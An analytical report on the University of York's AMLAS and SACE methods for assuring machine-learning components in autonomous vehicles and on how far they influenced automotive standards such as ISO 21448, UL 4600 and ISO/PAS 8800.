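# The influence of York's machine-learning assurance methods on automotive and AI safety standards

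## Safety cases, safety standards and the York research group

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering concerned with showing that a machine is safe enough before it goes into use. For most of its history, the machines followed designs and programs that engineers had written out in full. Cars now carry components that learnt their behaviour from data, such as the software that detects pedestrians in camera images, and the older assurance methods suit these components badly. In February 2021 a group at the University of York, in England, published a method for them called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Between 2019 and 2024, American, British and international standards bodies issued their own documents on automated vehicles and on AI in cars, and some of these resemble the York work. It is hard to establish whether their committees borrowed from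 York, partly because York had already influenced the field in the 1990s with work unrelated to machine learning.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Even a sound safety case for a robot in a warehouse does not cover its use on a public pavement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes its wording of the definition from Def Stan 00-56, a UK Ministry of Defence safety standard. The chain of claims, reasoning and evidence inside a safety case is called its assurance argument.

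The main alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive standard, which specifies steps, tests or design features. A manufacturer that meets these requirements can claim to conform. When a safety case is required, the manufacturer chooses the methods and must persuade a reviewer that they were enough. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, works this way. According to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), the standard requires a safety argument but sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the engineer who led its development, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

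UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports an example that Koopman later gave. A manufacturer might claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, and support this with the claims that it manoeuvres around pedestrians it has detected and that it stops if it cannot manoeuvre. When the argument is written out, a reviewer can see that neither supporting claim covers a pedestrian the vehicle never detected.

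Many standards mix the two approaches. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems, calls for many work products (documents and other outputs that prove an activity took place). *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes safety cases as also mandatory under the standard.

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It credits their conceptual basis to two groups in the 1990s: Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the British consultancy Adelard. Both groups built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. A committee may therefore require a safety case without having been influenced by York.

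A committee may also have reasons to hesitate over safety cases. Habli and colleagues, all three of them at York, call the evidence for their value poor, consisting largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of single projects. Critics point to the cost and to confirmation bias, since an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons that it is. Others think the money would be better spent on following detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry. Habli and colleagues note that hardly any safety activity has been properly tested, and they do not conclude that safety cases fail. They think the useful comparison is between a safety-case regime and its alternatives.

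### Drawing an argument

York's best-known contribution from the 1990s is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for safety arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for practitioners, maintains the notation's definition. The sample elements in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) are enough to build a small argument.

A rectangle at the top of the page, called the goal, holds the claim that a machine is acceptably safe. A parallelogram beneath it gives the strategy, which is to argue that the designers have eliminated every hazard. Beside the strategy, one element lists the identified hazards as context, and an oval marked with an A records the assumption that this list contains every credible hazard. The smaller goals below the strategy each cover one hazard, and the first is the claim that the designers have eliminated hazard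 H1. A circle under that goal, called a solution, refers to the evidence, which is a fault tree for H1. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause a hazard. Solid arrowheads show what supports what, and hollow ones attach the context and the assumption.

Drawing an argument in this notation does not make it true, as SCSC states explicitly, but it gives critics specific claims and assumptions to challenge. An assumption attached to a strategy applies to everything argued under it, so finding one credible hazard missing from the hazard list undermines the top claim, however good the fault trees are.

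Engineers who have built such an argument often want to reuse its structure. An argument pattern is a template with blanks to fill in, for example "{system} is sufficiently safe in {environment}". York researchers extended GSN to cover patterns in 1997, and AMLAS combines a set of patterns with a process for producing the evidence they need. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that patterns save effort and spread good practice, but warn that reusing an argument where it does not belong can be dangerous. It is unclear how often companies reuse patterns. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of it, particularly between organisations.

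### What machine learning upsets

In conventional software, a team specifies what a program must do, writes the code and checks it against the specification. Paterson and colleagues explain why this sequence does not work for machine learning. In supervised learning, the main kind AMLAS addresses, developers collect *n* examples, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), each pairing an input *x* with its correct label *y*. They assume that an unknown function *f* produced the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and run a training procedure that searches for a function *h* close to *f*. For a traffic-sign detector, *x* is a camera frame, and one high-definition frame contains 1920 × 1080 × 3 values, or about 6.2 million. Developers learn an approximation from examples because nobody knows how to write *f* down.

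The examples thus take the place of a detailed specification, but an incomplete one, because no data set holds every combination of road, light and weather. Reading the code does not help much, because the behaviour of *h* depends on a great many numerical weights and a reviewer cannot say what each is for. Testing on the training examples is not enough, since *h* may get all of them right and still fail on a new frame. A detector can also cause harm when it identifies a sign correctly. Paterson and colleagues describe one that misjudges the sign's position, so that a car stops on a motorway for a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the junction.

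No part has broken in that example, and the program may be running exactly as built. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Newer automotive standards try to address harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functional insufficiencies, shortcomings of specification or performance that can cause harm without any fault, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles, concentrates on machine learning, and describes safety-related properties on which a manufacturer can build an assurance argument.

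### How a standard comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that outside experts write. For car electronics, they work under subcommittee ISO/TC 22/SC 32, whose working group 14 is responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's members are national standards bodies. An interested country usually runs a mirror committee, which follows the international committee, sends it experts and comments, and decides the national vote. For example, the German catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) pairs working group 14 with a committee of the German standards body. The aim is consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important party maintains a serious objection, even if some disagree.

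Drafts circulate for comment before they become standards. Voting on the draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), ran from 20 January to 14 April 2021, and the final text appeared in June 2022. An idea can enter a standard through an expert who drafts a clause, a national comment or a late revision. The foreword, as in ISO (2022), credits the committee as a whole. Influence is hard to trace because the published text seldom shows who proposed what.

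Underwriters Laboratories convened a panel from industry, government, insurance, universities and a consumer group for UL 4600. Panel members proposed text, reviewed it and voted. Anyone can propose changes to the standard at any time.

A publicly available specification (PAS) is faster to produce than a full standard and needs less consensus, so ISO can use one as a first attempt. ISO published ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles -- Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019. In June 2022 it replaced this with the full ISO 21448, which widened the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on vehicles already in use. ISO/PAS 8800 is also on its way to becoming a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October registered two parts of a full ISO 8800 series as new projects, one on definitions and the other, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part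 2*, on general requirements. The British Standards Institution (BSI) also publishes documents called PAS, but these do not pass through ISO's committees.

In these documents, normative text states what a user must do to claim conformity, often with the word "shall", and informative text explains or illustrates. A York idea in a normative clause therefore constrains every company that claims to conform, while the same idea in an informative annex is advice. Conformity is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

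### York's two bodies of work

York's safety-case research began in the early 1990s with a project to build software support for safety arguments, which produced GSN. Later in the decade, Kelly's doctoral thesis settled the notation's meaning and provided a method for using it. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an impact account from about 2013, lists uses in defence, rail, air traffic control and medicine, and cites Adelard's estimate that 75% of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. It also records that Part 10 of ISO 26262 cites Kelly's thesis and names GSN as a suitable technique. The university wrote the account to demonstrate its influence, but readers can check the citation in the published standard.

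The machine-learning guidance is much newer. It comes from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, funded by York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. The programme officially launched in July 2018, according to the University of York's *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme* (2018). It produced AMLAS, for a single machine-learning component, and then SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), for the whole system around it. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, says it started in January 2024.

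York's earlier work on safety cases and its later work on machine-learning assurance share people and methods. McDermid published on safety arguments in 1994 and directed the new programme in 2018, and the AMLAS patterns use GSN. This overlap makes it easy to mistakenly credit the later work with the earlier work's success. A standard that recommends GSN or cites Kelly draws on York's work of the 1990s, but that is not evidence that anyone on the committee had read AMLAS.

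### The order of publication

| Date | Document | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ISO/PAS 21448 | ISO | Safety of the intended functionality, first version |
| February 2020 | PAS 1881 | BSI | Safety of automated-vehicle trials |
| April 2020 | UL 4600, first edition | Underwriters Laboratories | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles |
| February 2021 | AMLAS | University of York | Safety case for a machine-learning component |
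| March 2021 (month inferred) | PAS 1882 | BSI | Data from automated-vehicle trials, for investigating incidents |
| March 2022 | UL 4600, second edition | Underwriters Laboratories | Revised requirements |
| June 2022 | ISO 21448 | ISO | Safety of the intended functionality, full standard |
| August 2022 | SACE | University of York | Safety case for a whole autonomous system |
| March 2023 | UL 4600, third edition | UL Standards & Engagement | Adds autonomous trucks |
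| 2024 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | Functional safety and AI, in any industry |
| December 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | AI in road vehicles |

PAS 1881 appeared on 27 February 2020, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*. The month for PAS 1882 is less certain because it rests on an item of 30 March 2021 in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's news list, about an unnamed standard that York's Mark Nicholson helped to steer. The Centre's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* dates the launch of AMLAS to 2022, but the first version is dated February 2021 and the university announced it on 4 February that year. SACE was first issued on 29 July 2022, according to the change history in Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, and York announced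 it in August. ISO/IEC TR 5469 was still a draft in March 2023, when Simkin (2023) surveyed the field in *AI and Functional Safety*.

AMLAS cannot have shaped ISO/PAS 21448, PAS 1881 or the first edition of UL 4600, because all three came out before it. AMLAS itself cites ISO/PAS 21448 and UL 4600. ISO 21448 was published later, in June 2022, but its draft went to the vote two weeks before York announced AMLAS, so any direct influence would have had to come through comments and later revision.

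The argument from dates applies only to the AMLAS document itself. York researchers were publishing on machine-learning assurance by 2019, including early versions of the argument patterns, and a committee could have seen those papers before AMLAS existed. For the later documents, the dates show only that borrowing was possible.

When a York method and a standard cover the same topic, there are four possible outcomes. The committee *adopted* an idea if the standard contains it in recognisably York form and a citation, an acknowledgement or distinctive wording ties it to York. The committee *reframed* an idea if there is a similar tie but it changed the vocabulary, structure or force, for instance by turning a required activity into an informative example. York and the committee reached an idea *in parallel* if both have it and the dates, a shared earlier source or ordinary engineering sense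 explain the match without borrowing. The committee *left out* an idea if the York guidance requires it and the standard does not.

It is difficult to tell whether a standards committee adapted an idea from York or developed a similar one independently, even when the wording is similar. The AMLAS definition of a safety case came from Def Stan 00-56, and any committee could have taken the same words from there.

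## What the York methods ask a developer to do

AMLAS divides the work into six stages and 17 activities, which a team carries out alongside the ordinary development of a machine-learning component. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues assign one of 34 letter codes, from A to HH, to every document, data set and model that the activities use or produce. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a blank GSN argument pattern with the evidence from that stage. The six completed arguments form the component's safety case. Because the process diagrams and the patterns use the same letters, a reviewer can start from a claim, for instance that the images carry accurate labels, and find the document that has to support it.

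| Stage | Activities | Main inputs | Outputs | Top claim of the argument pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assurance scoping | 1–2 | System safety requirements (A); descriptions of environment (B), system (C) and component (D) | The component's share of the safety requirements (E); scoping argument (G) | The component satisfies its share of the requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | 3–5 | E | Machine-learning safety requirements (H); validation results (J); requirements argument (K) | The model satisfies the component's share of the requirements |
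| 3. Data management | 6–9 | H | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); development, internal test and verification data (N, O, P); data generation log (Q); validation results (S); data argument (T) | The data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | 10–12 | H, N, O | Development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X); learning argument (Y) | The development of the model is sufficient |
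| 5. Model verification | 13–14 | H, P, V | Verification results (Z) and log (AA); verification argument (CC) | The model satisfies each machine-learning safety requirement |
| 6. Model deployment | 15–17 | A, B, C, V; operational scenarios (EE) | Erroneous behaviour log (DD); integration test results (FF); deployment argument (HH) | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the real system |

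The six blank patterns (F, I, R, W, BB and GG) are also inputs, one for each stage.

### From the crossing to the bounding box

Stage 1 starts from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The engineers who write the system safety requirements must show how a wrong output from the machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard. The team then decides which requirements the component must meet. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct positions, when the vehicle is 50 metres away.

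This requirement does not specify an algorithm or a metric. It also depends on the rest of the vehicle. The requirement on the detector may be less strict if another component that does not use machine learning can also find pedestrians. Human supervision can have the same effect, as long as the team allows for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

The top claim of the stage 1 pattern comes with an assumption that the system safety process identified the right requirements for the component. Nothing in AMLAS supports that assumption, so support for it has to come from the vehicle's safety case.

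A training procedure cannot use a phrase like "in their correct positions", so in stage 2 the team turns it into a measurable requirement. An object detector usually marks a pedestrian with a rectangle on the camera image, called a bounding box. The crossing requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box can be at most 44 by 110.

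The tolerance applies only to boxes the detector produces, so a detector that misses a pedestrian does not violate it. The example therefore needs more performance requirements. The detector must place its target within 5 pixels of the true position, and it must identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. AMLAS also calls for robustness requirements, which cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In the example, the detector must perform as required across the range of lighting it will meet and recognise a person in any pose.

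Hawkins and colleagues take these figures from a 2020 paper whose first author, Lydia Gauerhof, worked at the car-parts supplier Bosch. They do not show how a requirement at 50 metres leads to 10%, 5 pixels or 0.93, which a real project would have to do. Under AMLAS, experts can review such a translation, or the team can simulate a vehicle whose detector only just meets the requirements and check whether the vehicle behaves safely. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still listed how to define precise metrics for these requirements as an open question.

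The argument for stage 2 has two branches. The first is the claim that the new requirements are a valid translation of the old ones, which the validation results (J) support. The second is the claim that the model satisfies the new requirements, with a separate claim for each performance and robustness requirement. Black squares on the diagram, called assurance claim points, mark where a reader needs further grounds for confidence, and the arguments about data and model learning attach there. These arguments give reasons to trust the process that produced the detector, but the evidence that it finds pedestrians comes from verification.

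### Four criteria for the data

In stage 3 the team writes requirements for the data before collecting any. These have to cover four properties.

Relevance means that the data matches the place where the component will work. For a detector on a car, the images should be taken from positions like that of the car's camera, which rules out aerial photographs of roads. Completeness means that the data covers the conditions the component will meet. For a vehicle that drives at all hours, the data should include images taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under street lamps.

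Accuracy depends largely on the labels. When a parked van hides half a pedestrian, labellers need a rule for marking where that pedestrian is, and the sample rule in AMLAS is to mark the part of the body closest to the roadway. Balance concerns how the examples are distributed. A data set can hold equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians and still contain few taken at night. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose reported accuracy was excellent although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

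Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve, because each added condition multiplies the number of cases to cover. A road-sign classifier with 43 signs, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of obstruction has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will never cover them all, but they ask the team to find the gaps and explain why the resulting system is safe anyway. The same approach applies to reused data. The open data set JAAD is carefully labelled and shows pedestrians in many poses, but it covers a limited range of crossings, so a team that reuses it may have to justify the choice for the roads where its vehicle will drive.

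The four criteria predate AMLAS. They come from a 2019 survey that Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of York wrote with Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so a standard that includes the same four criteria did not necessarily take them from AMLAS.

### Why the developers do not see the verification data

The team produces three separate data sets. Developers build candidate models with the development data and compare them on the internal test data. The people who gather the verification data try to find realistic situations that make the model fail, including awkward combinations such as fog, rain and ice together with an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Data that represent normal driving will rarely include such a case, even though the vehicle may meet it.

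AMLAS requires the team to hide the verification data from the developers. If the developers learnt that their model had missed a particular cyclist in fog, they could add that image to the training data or pick a model that happened to get it right. The failure would vanish from the results, but the model might still miss other cyclists in fog. Hidden data test whether the model copes with the whole class of situations.

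Machine-learning developers ordinarily hold back some test data, and AMLAS includes this as the internal test data. It goes further by adding a second, hidden test set and a log (AA) in which the team records how it prevented leaks. Hawkins and colleagues want independence to increase with the criticality of the model, which for some models may mean separate teams or even separate organisations.

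York has since changed its guidance on verification data. In the 2021 text, all three data sets have to meet the data requirements. Paterson and colleagues now say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because they should over-represent difficult cases. This makes sense, but the argument pattern in the same paper still applies all four criteria to all three sets. A developer who follows the pattern literally would have to claim that the verification data are balanced, even though they should not be.

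### Training, checking and installing the model

In stage 4 the developers train candidate models and record in the development log why they chose the type of model, how they set its parameters and which software they used. They run each candidate on the internal test data and choose among those that pass. The choice usually involves a trade-off, since one candidate may miss fewer pedestrians while another raises fewer false alarms. In the learning argument, the developers use the test results and the log to support the claim that the model and the way they built it suit the safety requirements.

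AMLAS links every stage to a feedback loop so that the team can return to an earlier stage after a failed test. In one example, a model does badly on images with bright sunlight, and the team may return to stage 3 to collect more of them. Sometimes the team has to reconsider the safety requirements. The loop also includes the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who may have to reassess the risk of a hazard if analysis of the model's outputs reveals a new way to fail.

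Stage 5 requires at least one verification activity for every machine-learning safety requirement. For the crossing, the team would need to use the hidden data to test box size, position and the presence of people across combinations of the relevant lighting and poses. The team could also blur parts of the images, as dirt on a lens would, and measure how much blur the detector tolerates.

The alternative to testing is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a stated property, such as local robustness. A trained model *h* is locally robust at an image *x* if, for a small number *ε*, *h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every image *x*′ whose pixel values each differ from those of *x* by no more than *ε*. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a proof may have little relevance to performance on the road. Knowing that a network withstands pixel changes below 0.06 on one image does little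 to show how it will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues add that these techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses.

The verification pattern allows testing, proof or both, and it includes a claim that the verification was independent of the development. Developers have to construct their own arguments for two of its supporting claims, because there is no template for them. These claims are that the test platform sufficiently represents the real one, and that the mathematical model in a proof represents the learnt model and its surroundings.

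In Stage 6, the team puts the model into the vehicle. The team must monitor the assumptions behind the model during operation and plan for their failure. If the developers trained the pedestrian detector for daylight, the car could measure the light level and hand control to a human driver when it drops too low. A vehicle without a driver would need some other safe response.

The team must also predict the detector's errors and design the vehicle to tolerate them. For example, if the detector loses a known pedestrian behind an obstacle for a few frames, the vehicle can assume the person is still there. In another example, the model has a required accuracy of 80%, and the vehicle acts on the majority result from several successive frames. If errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. In practice, fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will often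 hide them in the next, so the gain could be much smaller.

After integration, the developer has to test whether the whole vehicle meets its safety requirements in a set of operational scenarios. The tests can use simulation, real hardware connected to a simulator, or a test track. In the deployment argument, the developer claims in one branch that the component meets its requirements after integration, and in the other that it will continue to meet them in operation. The second claim needs evidence of observed behaviour in use, for which Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to separate York guidance. In the 2021 text, the description of Activity 17 repeats that of Activity 14, so readers have to work out the correct inputs from the rest of the stage.

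Paterson and colleagues redesigned stage 6 in their 2025 paper, which uses a stop-sign detector as its example. The stage now has four activities, bringing the method's total to 18, and the letter codes run to JJ. A log of deployment assumptions replaces the log of erroneous behaviour, and in a new activity developers check that the vehicle's hardware and software match their assumptions. The 2021 version is the relevant one for comparisons with standards published by 2024.

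### What AMLAS leaves out

Hawkins and colleagues restrict AMLAS to the machine-learning component. The system safety requirements, including the targets for acceptable risk, come from outside AMLAS, which only suggests some places to look for such targets: the performance of an existing system, current standards, and the views of experts and users.

The guidance concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the component goes into use, and particularly on classification. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its advice on safety requirements and data may help with other kinds of learning. Paterson and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which another group applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis. The first two stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers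 had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. The 2025 paper is mainly about traditional components such as image classifiers and does not cover large language models.

York published the first version of AMLAS before validating the process, which it planned to do in the following months with case studies from several industries. Anyone who adopted the method in 2021 had no record of results and was relying on its reasoning and on the experts who had reviewed the draft.

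Because AMLAS has a narrow scope, Hawkins and colleagues tell readers not to use it alone and recommend combining it with documents such as ISO/PAS 21448 and UL 4600 (misprinted as "UL4000"). The July 2026 version of the SACE guidance still has the misprint.

### The argument for the whole system

SACE provides much of what AMLAS assumes is already in place. It has eight stages and 31 activities, and Hawkins and colleagues structure it like AMLAS, with lettered artefacts, a feedback loop and an argument pattern at the end of each stage. The top claim is that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument supports this claim in two parts, covering operation inside and outside the conditions that the designers planned for.

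The crossing example shows how the two methods could fit together. In stage 1 of SACE, engineers define the conditions of use in an operational domain model, which car makers usually call an operational design domain. The model needs enough detail to capture differences that affect safety, so one for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately. The engineers then describe scenarios, such as the guidance's example of an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian approaching a crossing without signals.

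In stage 2, the engineers look for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines a scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system, such as a vehicle deciding not to slow down for a pedestrian on a wet road. In stage 3, they write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the vehicle must behave to control these hazards. In stages 4 to 6, they turn the concept into safety requirements, check that the design can meet them, and look for new failures that the design might introduce.

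The engineers repeat this work at each level of detail, from the vehicle down to its subsystems. A requirement at level *n* needs evidence at that level, a design at level *n* + 1 that develops it further, or both. In this way they could derive a requirement to identify pedestrians from 50 metres, and would then apply AMLAS to the detector. Stage 7 covers operation outside the planned conditions, and stage 8 covers verification of the system.

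SACE covers only a single autonomous system and only activities before deployment, and it excludes legal and ethical questions. It also assumes that somebody has already settled what "sufficiently safe" means. AMLAS takes its risk targets from the system level, and SACE takes its acceptance criteria from outside, so following both would not give a company a method for deciding how many missed pedestrians are tolerable.

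### Ethics and general-purpose AI

York took up the ethical questions in a broader framework called the BIG argument, short for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a whole-system approach to safety cases for AI. According to York's funder, Lloyd's Register Foundation, it builds on three earlier York methods: AMLAS for components, SACE for systems, and Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE) for ethics. In the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, John McDermid, who directs the centre, presented it mainly as a consolidation of existing work.

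AMLAS, the component-level method, was written for image classifiers, but Habli and colleagues intend the BIG argument for both narrow AI and general-purpose systems that run on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The framework keeps older principles of safety engineering, such as sensitivity to context and effort in proportion to risk. The AMLAS paper of the same year does not cover language models, so a developer who wants to make a BIG argument about one cannot carry out the six stages of AMLAS as they stand.

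BIG appeared in March 2025, three months after ISO/PAS 8800, so the published framework cannot have influenced that document. The experts now working on the full ISO 8800 series could have read BIG.

### Criticism from Warwick and Wayve

The most direct criticism of AMLAS comes from Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025). They credit AMLAS with producing evidence throughout the development of a machine-learning component, but make three objections. They propose their own framework, so they have a reason to look for gaps. Their bibliography lists AMLAS under a title, journal and set of authors that match neither the 2021 guidance nor the 2025 AMLAS paper, so it is unclear which version they assessed.

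Chen and colleagues first object to the effort AMLAS requires, because it needs unusual kinds of evidence, such as assessments of data quality and robustness, that are complex and expensive to produce. The 34 artefacts and thousands of combinations of conditions in AMLAS support this objection. But Chen and colleagues give no figures for the cost, and much of it would arise under any method that addressed the same risks properly. A company that skipped the data analysis would save money but wouldn't know where its data were sparse.

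Their second objection is that AMLAS concentrates on assurance during development and does not fully address systems that learn or adapt in use. AMLAS does not cover learning in use, but it states openly that its guidance is for offline learning. The objection to its focus on development is stronger. Stage 6 requires monitoring in operation, but the 2021 guidance leaves the evidence from operation to another document, and SACE excludes activities after deployment. A developer who combines AMLAS and SACE therefore still has less guidance on operation than on development.

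The 2025 paper narrows this gap. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements while it runs, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. They report a case of the second kind from an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Deployment revealed that the system could classify a sample correctly as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the team had to revisit its original hazard analysis. The paper still lists monitoring mechanisms as an open question and continuous assurance as future work.

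York researchers have themselves argued, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the system goes out of service. They criticise many safety cases for frontier AI because they justify a model mainly at the point of deployment. They compare frontier models with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development and not merely because they pass their tests. AMLAS covers development well, but Chen and colleagues are largely right about how it handles the period from deployment until the system goes out of service.

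The third objection is that AMLAS is mostly conceptual, depends on manual work and has little software to support it. This description is fair. A team has to fill in each of the six patterns, and the guidance provides no tool for this or for updating the argument when the model changes. Paterson and colleagues also list practical toolsets as future work. The alternative from Chen and colleagues currently has the same problem. A full safety case in their framework has at least 150 subcases, which engineers enter in Excel templates, and the software to turn these into diagrams does not yet exist.

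Chen and colleagues say that one set of argument templates from other researchers does not explore its links to the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS does better because its first stage ties the component to the hazards of the system, its top claim supports a higher-level argument, and since 2022 SACE has offered a pattern for that argument. The connection still assumes that the system-level requirements are right, and only the system's safety case can justify that assumption.

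The other complaint is that a paper on system safety and machine learning does not map its ideas to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. This complaint also applies to AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues name standards to read alongside the guidance, and Paterson and colleagues suggest using ISO 21448 with it, but neither text matches the AMLAS activities to the clauses of a standard. A car maker that has completed all six stages must still work out which requirements of each standard its evidence satisfies.

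## Who sat on the committees and what they say York contributed

Committee members are the best sources on where a standard's ideas came from, but few have described the work in public. Most accounts of York's contribution come from the university, its funder or people who have worked with it.

### York's own account

The most detailed source is the University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, an impact case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. The results help determine how much public money each university receives, so universities have a financial reason to describe their influence generously. According to UKRI (2023), the UK's main public research funder, universities submitted more than 6,000 of these case studies, each a five-page account of what research achieved outside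 academia. They have little room to document that influence, because the form suggests about 750 words for the impact and at most ten references.

York's most specific claim is that Tim Kelly, whose thesis settled the meaning of GSN, was invited onto the BSI committee for ISO 26262 to draft the material on safety cases in Part 10. This is easier to believe than most of York's claims because York names the person, the task and the passage, and Part 10 cites his thesis. But Part 10 is a guideline to the rest of the standard and imposes no requirements. York refers to the 2018 edition, but its earlier impact account recorded the citation in about 2013, so at least part of Kelly's influence is older than any of the machine-learning guidance. He left York in June 2019, before AMLAS appeared.

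York also took part in the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA), an industry group that publishes guidelines for car software. York and Jaguar Land Rover founded its working group on safety cases, which produced the *Guidelines for Automotive Safety Arguments* in September 2019. York says it is recognised as "a significant contributor" to them, which is a weaker claim than authorship. A related 2013 paper on safety cases under ISO 26262 has nine authors, of whom only Ibrahim Habli appears in the case study's list of York researchers. In a group like this, York's ideas are hard to separate from those of its partners.

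In its summary, York attributes its influence on standards, including ISO 26262, particularly to its "4+1" assurance principles for safety-critical software. Four of them concern key aspects of the software and its development, and the "+1" is confidence that the developers have achieved those four and have evidence for it. One of the four is that the intent of a design survives when engineers break a system into parts. Stage 2 of AMLAS reflects a similar concern, because the team has to show that a requirement about bounding boxes preserves the meaning of a requirement about pedestrians.

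York says British defence standards and guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club build on the 4+1 principles, but it gives no example of a car standard that uses them. As evidence of its influence on ISO 26262, York cites Kelly's drafting on safety cases.

York values the projects and products it influenced at more than £100 billion in total, and the world car market at about $2 trillion. These figures show how widely people use the standards, but not what York's contribution changed. Two of its other examples are more useful because readers can check them in public documents. The German PEGASUS project adopted York's safety-case approach for its safety argument, and Uber used GSN for the safety case of its autonomous vehicles. Both reflect York's general safety-case work.

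### The letters

York supports the case study with letters and identifies the writers by job title. Five of the writers come from organisations involved in cars or the related standards.

| Organisation | Writer's post | What York cites the letter for |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Director of vehicle systems safety | Influence on ISO 21448, ISO/TR 4804 and German standards |
| BSI | Director of sectors | Influence on British and international standards, which York does not name at that point |
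| Jaguar Land Rover | Functional safety specialist (retired) | Joint doctoral projects and staff training |
| HORIBA MIRA | Chief engineer for functional safety | Contributions to the MISRA guidelines and to safety of the intended functionality |
| Fraunhofer IESE | Executive director | Influence on VDE-AR-E 2842-61, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and a standard data model for assurance cases |

ISO/TR 4804 is a technical report on the safety of automated driving, and VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a German set of rules for developing autonomous systems. HORIBA MIRA is a British company that assesses vehicles, and Fraunhofer IESE is a German research institute for software engineering.

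Most of these organisations had worked closely with York. Bosch collaborated with York's autonomy programme, York had trained 100 people at Jaguar Land Rover, and Fraunhofer IESE was a partner in a joint research project. HORIBA MIRA later worked with York on a report for the British government (HORIBA MIRA, 2023). The letters may still be accurate, because collaborators are well placed to know what York contributed, including ideas that entered a draft through a conversation or a comment and were never cited. But York asked for the letters, chose which ones to use and quoted only a few phrases from them. It calls its research "influential" in ISO 21448 and the other documents without identifying a clause that came from York.

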